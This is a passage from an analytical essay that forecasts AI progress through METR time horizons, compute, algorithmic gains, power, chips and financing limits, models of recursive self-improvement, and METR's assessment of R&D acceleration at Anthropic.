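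Both of Naam's horizons also fall within the easy stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's tasks. If real work has a similar stretch, a slight improvement in reliability could move the 80% horizon from 9 minutes to nearly 30. The nine-hour figure on the other side of the comparison is uncertain too, because it comes from a conversion rule rather than a test of the model, and is more than twice the four hours he gives for Claude Mythos Preview.

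Newsroom America reports that OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, and that people disagree about how to interpret the difference. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At four months per doubling, real work would lag behind the benchmark by about 20 months, so a constant gap would delay the forecasts without overturning them. Naam's prediction of much slower progress depends on the gap continuing to widen, and his evidence for that is four months of data from one company.

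### Tests of judgement

OpenAI's classifier works only when it can establish an outcome, and METR's original tasks must have answers that a program can check. Both methods therefore have difficulty measuring judgement, such as choosing a promising research direction, where success is vague or slow to appear.

Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update included tasks of this kind that are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America, drawing on coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

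On the first task, METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, yet METR calls the level reached by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar," compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is a competent design and METR's staff want more than competence from a test they would use. On that reading, models have improved noticeably at designing tests but haven't yet produced one that METR would want.

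Ratings of this sort are ordinal, so they can't show whether models' judgement is improving as fast as their coding. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters can't assume that the doubling on coding tasks also applies to hard-to-check ones.

### What the extra activity produces

METR has also tried comparing AI with people by cost, which doesn't require a pass mark or an estimate of task length. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. In METR's tests, AI tends to cost less than people for small improvements and more for large ones.

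METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have made 82 improvements, which cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model to calculate that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, including time spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

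Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress on this live project, while the newer GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and the models started from code that volunteers had already improved many times.

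Software companies and their customers care more about finished products than about completed tasks. A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

A simple bottleneck could produce a difference that large. Suppose coding takes 36% of the work behind a release, and planning, testing, reviewing and other work take the remaining 64%. If developers code 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of the original time, so the same team can produce 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could produce only 56% more. With such a bottleneck, further doublings in coding ability would add little until AI also sped up the other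 work. The extra code may also be less valuable, which would fit the weak growth in downloads.

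## What drives the growth and how long it can last

AI systems have improved because developers bought faster chips, bought more of them, trained for longer, found better algorithms and data, and let finished models do more computing on each request. Only chip speed has much to do with Moore's law. Some of the other sources also have limits, and a few are already close to them.

### The share that comes from Moore's law

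Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Growth factors are easier to compare when converted to doublings per year, because doublings add while factors multiply. Fivefold growth is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings a year.

Older estimates suggested that the performance a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years. At that rate, better chips supply 0.4 to 0.5 of the 2.3 doublings a year, or about a fifth. Epoch AI's latest estimate is a doubling every 1.7 years since 2023, which raises the contribution of better chips to 0.58 doublings, or a quarter of the total. The estimate's 90% interval is 36% to 66% growth a year, which puts the share between 19% and 32%.

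A nine-year comparison gives the same rate as the three-year trend, which makes it less likely that the trend reflects only one good generation of chips. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is 37 times as much computing per dollar in nine years, or growth of 49% a year.

Spending on training has grown 3.5-fold a year, which adds about 1.8 doublings each year. Over a longer period, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found slower growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

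In another analysis, Epoch AI attributes the growth since 2018 to faster chips, more chips per training run and longer runs.

| | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | 0.50 |
| More chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 0.76 |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | 0.61 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17 times | 3.74 to 4.62 | 2.06 |

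The three parts multiply to only 3.6 because Epoch AI doesn't have every figure for every model. Faster chips account for about 27% of their combined growth, close to the share calculated from prices.

Moore's law accounts for only part of that quarter. If transistor density rises by 20% every three years, as TSMC's latest step suggests, it adds 0.09 doublings a year, or 4% of the growth in training compute. By Moore's original criterion, the cost per transistor, the contribution is zero. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, a developer with a fixed budget could buy 54 times as much computing after ten years. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would increase almost ten-million-fold over the same period.

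### How fast algorithms improve

Progress in algorithms is harder to measure than progress in chips, and estimates range from about 3× to 60× per year. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given capability score falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how quickly later models match earlier ones with less compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked the price of running models rather than the cost of training them.

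| Estimate | Improvement per year | Range | What falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's historical trend | 3 times | 2 to 6 | Training compute for equal performance, mainly at predicting text |
| Ho and colleagues, leading models | 6 times | 1 to 50 | Training compute for an equal capability score |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best algorithms | 9 times | 3 to 40 | The same |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | | Training compute to match a level already reached |
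| MIRI, weighted mean | 60 times | | The same |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5 to 10 times | | Price of running a model with an equal benchmark score |

Ho and colleagues' calculation shows why the ranges are so wide. In simplified form, they assume that

C = k · ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the return on compute, and b everything else, including algorithms and data. They found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models and that k was 0.168. To keep C constant while b rises, ln F has to fall by 0.297/0.168 = 1.77 a year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six. If k were half as large, the same data would give a factor of 34.

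MIRI's higher figures describe catching up, which is easier than building a new best model because the developer knows that the target is reachable and can train a small model on a large one's answers. The post's author expects a factor of about 20 over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, one participant thought the benchmark-based result overestimated even catch-up progress. These figures suggest how soon cheap models will match today's best, but a forecast of the best models should use the lower estimates.

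The prices that Gundlach and colleagues tracked also reflect cheaper chips. Dividing by 1.49 to remove that effect leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7, and competition between sellers presumably explains part of that.

Algorithmic progress may also depend on the growth of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to one change in network design, the switch from the older LSTM to the transformer, which most of today's language models use. Most of the rest came from the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and data.

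The advantage of the new methods grows with scale. An earlier estimate put ten years of algorithmic progress at a factor of 22,000, or 2.7 times a year, while Moore's law gives a factor of 32 over ten years. For small models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the algorithmic gain might be only a factor of 20, less than the gain from hardware. If large gains appear only at large scale, slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

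Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of the gain came from better training data. If so, the gain also depended partly on spending, since developers can pay experts to write and check examples.

On the conservative estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 3.9 doublings. Better chips account for 15% of those doublings. If algorithms improve ninefold a year, the chips' share drops to about 10%.

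### When each doubling takes more effort

Moore's law lasted only because the research effort behind it kept growing. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Transistor density had kept growing at roughly the same rate, but sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

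An 18-fold increase over about four decades is roughly 7% a year, or a doubling every ten years, which an industry can sustain for a long time. The cost of training leading AI models is growing 3.5-fold a year, so it doubles in less than seven months. The comparison is loose because not all of that spending is research, but no economy can support such a pace for four decades.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, looked for the same pattern in AI. They found that the numbers of AI papers and patents double every ten years, while computing resources double about every two. Their explanation treats research as a product of machines and people:

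Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

Y is research output, K computing, L the number of researchers and A their productivity. The exponent for people is the share of research organisations' output that goes to staff, about 80%. If only computing doubles, output is multiplied by 2^0.2, a rise of about 15%. Doubling output this way takes five doublings of computing, or ten years.

A count of papers is a poor measure of what AI can do, so Douglas and Verstyuk also built an index of benchmark results from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets. It doubles every two and a half to three years. They suggest that computing for AI research grew faster than computing in general. Nvidia's revenue was equivalent to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. An earlier study they cite found that the compute used to train leading models doubled every six months during those years. Compute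 therefore doubled five times in two and a half years, about the time the index takes to double once.

The index has no natural unit, because it rises when researchers introduce new benchmarks as well as when scores improve. But the formula shows how output can double on a steady schedule while each doubling requires 32 times as much computing. The schedule lasts only as long as someone can keep supplying these increases in computing.

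### Gains that developers can make only once

Some of the recent growth came from raising a share that cannot exceed 100%, or from stretching something that has a best length. Training time is an example. A developer who needs a model by a certain date can start early with today's chips and methods, or wait for better ones and train for less time. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of g each year, a run of T years accomplishes an amount proportional to

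T · g^(−T)

which is largest when T = 1/ln g. Epoch AI assumes that chips improve 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the limit on their length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If algorithms improve ninefold a year, the limit falls to 4.8 months, less than the six months that Asterisk gave for the largest runs of 2023. Once runs stop lengthening, if nothing else changes, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and its doubling time would rise from 5.2 months to 6.5. Developers could avoid this slowdown by using more chips in each run.

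Compute for reinforcement learning can similarly grow much faster than total training compute only for a while. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a developer's training compute, and the total grows fivefold a year. Raising its share to 10% within a year multiplies its compute by 50, and going from 10% to 50% the following year multiplies it by another 25. After that the share can only double once more, so compute for reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the total.

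However, developers keep the gains from the shift. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years instead of every seven months, they would end up about 11 times as long. If growth then returned to the slower rate, models would stay two years ahead of the slower trend.

Reasoning models also do better when they use more computing on each question. There is no fixed ceiling on how much they can use, but using more raises the cost of every request, and developers have to serve many users on the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. Demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, appears to grow about tenfold a year. If both rates held for two years, the ratio of demand to supply would rise almost ninefold. Smaller models that match today's best would close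 some of that gap, and higher prices would close the rest by reducing demand. Either way, developers would find it harder to keep increasing the computing used on each question.

### Electricity, chips and memory

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much power as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The price of electricity is a minor problem, since Fattorini and colleagues put energy at only 2 to 6% of the cost of developing a leading model. Developers have more trouble getting enough power to one site quickly. Epoch AI finds that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

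OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity kept tripling every year, it would reach 51 gigawatts by the end of 2028, roughly as much as all AI computing draws now. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 implies somewhat slower growth, about 2.5-fold a year if that means 12 gigawatts.

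The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest now is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At the same pace, the record would reach about 6 million by January 2028, but Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by then. This is only weak evidence of slower growth, because another company may build a larger site and developers can spread a training run over several sites.

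In 2025, chip production was limited less by the processors than by the memory attached to them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies two bottlenecks: high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips to move data faster, and the advanced packaging that joins them to a processor. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers still wanted more.

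Forecasters have worried about memory before. Asterisk's 2023 article noted that ordinary memory had become only 30 times as fast in twenty years, while processors had become 90,000 times as fast. It calculated that unless someone found a way around this, training compute could at most triple by 2030, and a model like GPT-5 would arrive in 2040. GPT-5 came out in 2025. Developers had used high-bandwidth memory and more efficient software, both of which the article had named as possible solutions. A bottleneck in one component gives everyone in the industry a reason to fix it, though doing so takes time and money.

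### How long the money can last

The big cloud companies spent $156.1 billion on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. In June, Epoch AI expected the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would need savings or outside money.

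Lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's data centres and chips. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan in November 2025. Investors committed $34.5 billion of the debt to buy Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease. Broadcom, which benefits from the sale, promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the debt Broadcom supports pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no such promise and is last in line for repayment, so it pays 8.5%.

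Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and the evidence supports that for the next year or two. But Broadcom's guarantee moves the risk to a supplier whose income depends on the same boom, so a fall in AI revenue could hurt borrowers and guarantors at the same time.

The total supply of chips sets a later limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold, so the leading companies could outgrow the industry by taking a larger share. If the two companies started with a combined 20% and both grew fourfold a year while the world's stock grew threefold, they would be using all of it in 5.6 years. If the stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, the current growth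 rate of new chip capacity, it would take 3.4 years.

After that, the leading developers could keep up fourfold annual growth only if the whole industry grew as fast. With computing per dollar improving 49% a year, investment would have to rise 2.7-fold annually. It would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy. Even flat investment would add to the stock of chips for years, so Epoch AI does not predict that growth will stop suddenly.

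### Whether there is enough data

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times today's compute by 2030 if the current trend continues. Under the Chinchilla recipe, model size and training data both grow with the square root of compute, so 3,000 times the compute would call for about 55 times as much data.

Developers once increased training data at a similar speed. Asterisk gives 300 to 400 billion tokens for GPT-3 and, from outside estimates, about 8 trillion for GPT-4, some 20 times as many within three years. But developers did this by collecting existing text, and the supply of good text grows much more slowly.

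Developers can also generate synthetic data with AI, choose existing text more carefully or have models practise on tasks with checkable answers. If Epoch AI is right that better data produced much of the recent software progress, improving the data can partly make up for a shortage of it.

### Slowing from 2027

Toby Ord, in his 2026 discussion with Tremlett, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He thinks much of the recent progress came from letting models use more computation on each question, which developers cannot keep increasing at the same rate. The limit on training time and the rising share of reinforcement learning also suggest a slowdown at about that time.

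Epoch AI expects the main trends in compute, spending and power to continue through 2030, and it has found no near-term obstacle to financing them. But in its analysis of the leading companies' compute, it says that compute can't keep scaling this way without a fundamental change in the world. Both views can be right if the one-off gains end first and the supply of chips and money becomes the main limit around the end of the decade.

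Growth in new computing capacity has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Spending by the leading developers is still growing. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

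Progress would continue even if compute grew more slowly. The table assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year and that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, starting from today's rate of 14 points a year. The last column uses the rule that each five-point gain on the index doubles the 80% time horizon.

| Training compute grows each year by | Effective compute grows by | Index points per year | Time horizon doubles every |
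|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times (current trend) | 15 times | 14 | 4.3 months |
| 3.6 times (runs stop lengthening) | 11 times | 12 | 4.9 months |
| 2.5 times (in step with new chip capacity) | 7.5 times | 10 | 5.8 months |
| 1.49 times (better chips only) | 4.5 times | 8 | 7.8 months |

With better chips alone, time horizons would still double about as often as METR found for 2019 to 2025. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because some of today's 14 points come from the one-off shift to reinforcement learning. Algorithms would also improve more slowly if their largest gains depend on scale, or if researchers had fewer chips for experiments.

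## Whether AI that does AI research bends the curve

The forecasts in the last table assume that algorithms improve threefold a year no matter who does the research, but AI systems now do part of it. If each system helps to build a better one sooner, the doubling time could keep shrinking even while growth in spending slows. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. If it is strong enough, any forecast with a fixed doubling time, including one modelled on Moore's law, will be too slow.

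### Good's argument as an equation

I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an "intelligence explosion" starts with an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so each machine could design a better one.

A chain of improvements doesn't have to explode, however. In Naam's model with fixed computing, every machine was better than the last, yet none ever passed 4. The outcome depends on how much each gain in intelligence speeds up the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, begins with the equation that most recent models of the loop use:

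dI/dt = c · I^k

Here, I is intelligence on some scale, t is time, c is a constant, and k sets the strength of the feedback. Doubling I multiplies the speed of progress by 2^k. Felten's equation for machine design used a logarithm instead of a power, which is why his curve rose only slightly faster than a straight line.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by I^k and integrate. If k is 1, the result is ordinary exponential growth, I = I₀ · e^(ct). For any other k it is

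I(t) = [I₀^(1−k) + (1−k) · c · t]^(1/(1−k))

When k is below 1, intelligence grows as a power of time, which is slower than any exponential. With k = 0.5, for example, it eventually grows with the square of time. When k is above 1, the term (1−k) is negative, so the bracket shrinks and reaches zero at

t* = I₀^(1−k) / ((k−1) · c)

The exponent outside the bracket is also negative, so I becomes infinite at that moment. Each case in the table starts at 1, with c set so that the exponential case doubles every two years.

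| k | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 7.5 | Never |
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 32 | Never |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 70 | In year 29 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 56 | | In year 6 |

The four curves are still close together after two years. Even after five, it would be hard to tell k = 1 from k = 1.1 with noisy data, although the k = 1 curve keeps doubling at a fixed interval forever and the k = 1.1 curve reaches infinity by year 29.

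Hardly anyone who uses these models expects a real system to reach infinity. Something missing from the equation must start to limit growth by the date t*. The equation could still describe a long stretch of growth well before then, just as an exponential describes the early part of an S-curve.

### The one result that doesn't depend on the unit

The value of k depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If I grows exponentially, then k = 1, but for the same machines ln I grows linearly, which gives k = 0.

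Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't change the date on which a curve becomes infinite. If k = 2 and I starts at 1, the solution is I = 1/(1 − ct), which becomes infinite at t = 1/c. Its logarithm, −ln(1 − ct), grows much more slowly but becomes infinite at the same time. The same is true of any scale that rises without bound whenever I does. People who argue over whether AI progress is linear or exponential may therefore be arguing about units, but a claim that progress will become infinite by a certain date is about the machines, whichever of these scales is used.

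A measure of performance can become infinite even when the performance itself has a maximum. Engineers often rate equipment by the average time between failures, which becomes infinite if a system stops making mistakes, even though its share of correct answers has only reached 100%. METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean that a system could do METR's kind of task at any length with perfect reliability, but it might still be bad at learning on the job or having original ideas. For this reason, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers time horizons a poor way to detect an intelligence explosion, and even a horizon chart that turned vertical would not prove that one was happening.

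### Returns to research

Economists have a way to estimate the strength of the feedback without measuring intelligence. They start from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is efficiency, the amount of AI work a developer gets from a given amount of computing. L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

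With a fixed number of human researchers, the power of A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so progress is slower than exponential. But when AI can do the research as well as people, the amount of labour grows with efficiency. If C is the computing power that a company gives its AI researchers, then L = C · A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

When AI does the research, the feedback exponent k becomes 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is greater than β. If ideas get harder to find at a constant rate, with β fixed at 0.5, human researchers alone give k = 0.5. If AI does the work and λ is 0.7, k rises to 1.2, and efficiency diverges even with a fixed stock of chips. If λ is only 0.4, k is 0.9 and progress stays slower than exponential.

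In this model, the amount of labour explodes because a more efficient system can run as more copies on the same chips. The model may understate the danger of an explosion, because AI systems doing research could also work on making their successors more intelligent. It may also overstate what an explosion would achieve, because much recent progress came from training on work that a program can grade, and even unlimited copies might not be good at other kinds of work.

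The model also treats thinking as the only thing research needs, although researchers have to test their ideas on chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes both:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

With the same chips, ten times the labour makes software progress 3.5 times as fast, and a thousand times makes it 45 times as fast, close to the factor of 50 that Yudkowsky guessed in his argument with Chollet. If the formula gives the percentage gain in efficiency each year, λ is 0.55, so an explosion on a fixed stock of chips is possible only if β is below 0.55.

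Even this may overstate the chance of an explosion, because the formula lets labour replace compute without limit. In practice, a team without spare chips can't test its ideas, however many it has.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis, which requires machines to improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far surpass people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and he thinks the evidence is against it because good ideas get harder to find, one slow component can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run out. He also notes that performance in chess and similar fields rose far more slowly than computing power.

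The economists' equation already includes his point about ideas through β, and diminishing returns still allow an explosion as long as β is smaller than λ. Moore's law, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, easily meets this condition. Chip density doubled about every two years while the number of researchers doubled every ten, so density doubled five times for each doubling of research effort. For growth to stay steady at those rates, λ must be five times β.

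The ratio for chips shows that "ideas get harder to find" can't settle the question without an estimate of how much harder. It doesn't mean progress in chip design is about to accelerate sharply, because Moore's law also needed ever more capital, and new factories take years to build however clever the designers are. The ratio for AI algorithms may also differ from the one for chips.

Thorstad's case is stronger on whether acceleration could last. Researchers can run out of training data or reach the limits of silicon or neural networks, and any of these could end the growth long before intelligence reached a theoretical maximum. His critics can accept all that and still worry, because a loop that stalled after making AI research ten times as fast would still compress a decade of progress into a year, even though it wouldn't be a singularity.

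The chess evidence is harder to use, since the same record is a straight line in Elo ratings and an exponential in winning odds.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes another obstacle, the time it takes to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next. The paper calls this the generation time. The usual equation leaves it out because it treats improvement as continuous, as if a system began to benefit from its successor before anyone had finished building it.

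In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described how AI research could make computing speed grow explosively. If AI did all the work of keeping Moore's law going, each doubling of chip speed would make the AI researchers run twice as fast, so they would finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling took two years, the speed would become infinite after four.

If making and testing a chip takes at least a month, no doubling can take less time than that. The first five doublings take 46.5 months, almost as before. After that, the chips double every month, which is exponential growth by a factor of 4,096 a year. Growth no longer becomes infinite, but it would still be far faster than any in the history of computing.

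If each generation of AI takes a fixed time to build, intelligence stays finite at every date, even if the gains grow explosively. In the continuous equation with k = 2 and c = 1, intelligence that starts at 1 becomes infinite after one unit of time. If instead each system's intelligence equals its predecessor's plus the square of its predecessor's, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is faster than any exponential, and the doubling time keeps shrinking. But if each generation takes six months, intelligence only reaches the last of those values after two and a half years.

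Intelligence can become infinite only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a limited time, and the gains add up without limit. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, shorten too slowly, because their total length has no limit. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, shorten quickly enough, because they never add up to more than two years. In that case, a gain of a single point per round would be enough, so the length of a round matters more than the size of its gain.

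In practice, improvement loops vary enormously in length. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Developing a better method for a model's initial training takes months, while an AI agent can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out unless the slower loops also advance.

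According to the paper, the generation time very likely has a floor. If so, progress would begin as an exponential at human speed, then speed up as AI took over more of the work and shortened the rounds. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential, and eventually it would level off. A fixed doubling time would describe both exponential phases well, but it would be much shorter in the second.

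An observer in the middle of the transition couldn't tell how it would end. If an index grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential, but it would never become infinite if the pattern continued. Whether a curve diverges depends on its entire future course, so no stretch of data can prove or rule out divergence. If a process is close to a boundary, existing measurements are also too rough to show which side it is on.

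### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders rarely see how much AI speeds up work at a leading developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed look so far. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR conducted some 15 interviews and examined Anthropic's internal records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. Anthropic also shared benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment but was given free use of Anthropic's models.

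The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends a good deal on its inputs. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

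| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published figure for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across different choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure is higher than the 1.7 because it had data on models not yet released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the unreleased models behind the recent acceleration include three that finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would be consistent with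 a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. The internal models are evidence against that reading, but there are only a few of them.

The ratio of 1.9 also depends on a point on the index meaning the same in 2026 as it did in 2024. Lewis's objection to the Epoch index applies fully here because METR's result compares two slopes. METR acknowledges that AECI could exaggerate progress because it concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. METR also suspects that the index has at times understated the growth in models' practical effects, which would make the true acceleration larger.

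Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

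The redactions weaken METR's finding on bottlenecks more than the figure of 1.9, which comes with an interval and a list of alternatives. METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress within 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, because its view changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis that others would need to judge it.

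KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought its host, Anthropic, had understated the acceleration in its public risk report in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

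### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, for example, it would be only 1.2 times the original rate without AI. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

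In informal polls in October, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae notes that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that under standard economic assumptions this increase makes individual researchers more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

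Greenblatt's formula can convert these claims into estimates of overall progress. By the last section's figures, better algorithms supply between 41% and 58% of the growth in effective compute, depending on whether they improve threefold or ninefold a year. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate and the index follows effective compute, software progress must become 2.7 to 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of total progress.

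That takes six to ten times the research labour if the compute for experiments stays fixed. Kwa's minimum of a twofold gain is far too small, since it would speed up total progress by only 20 to 30%. The staff's twelvefold gain would be more than enough. The true figure is probably between the two unless something besides labour has grown.

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. If labour and R&D compute both tripled, software progress would triple too, without anyone needing to be ten times as productive. In Greenblatt's formula, labour would then account for 55% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, and compute for the other 45%. Any new staff would further reduce AI's share of the gain, which Tadepalli puts at less than half.

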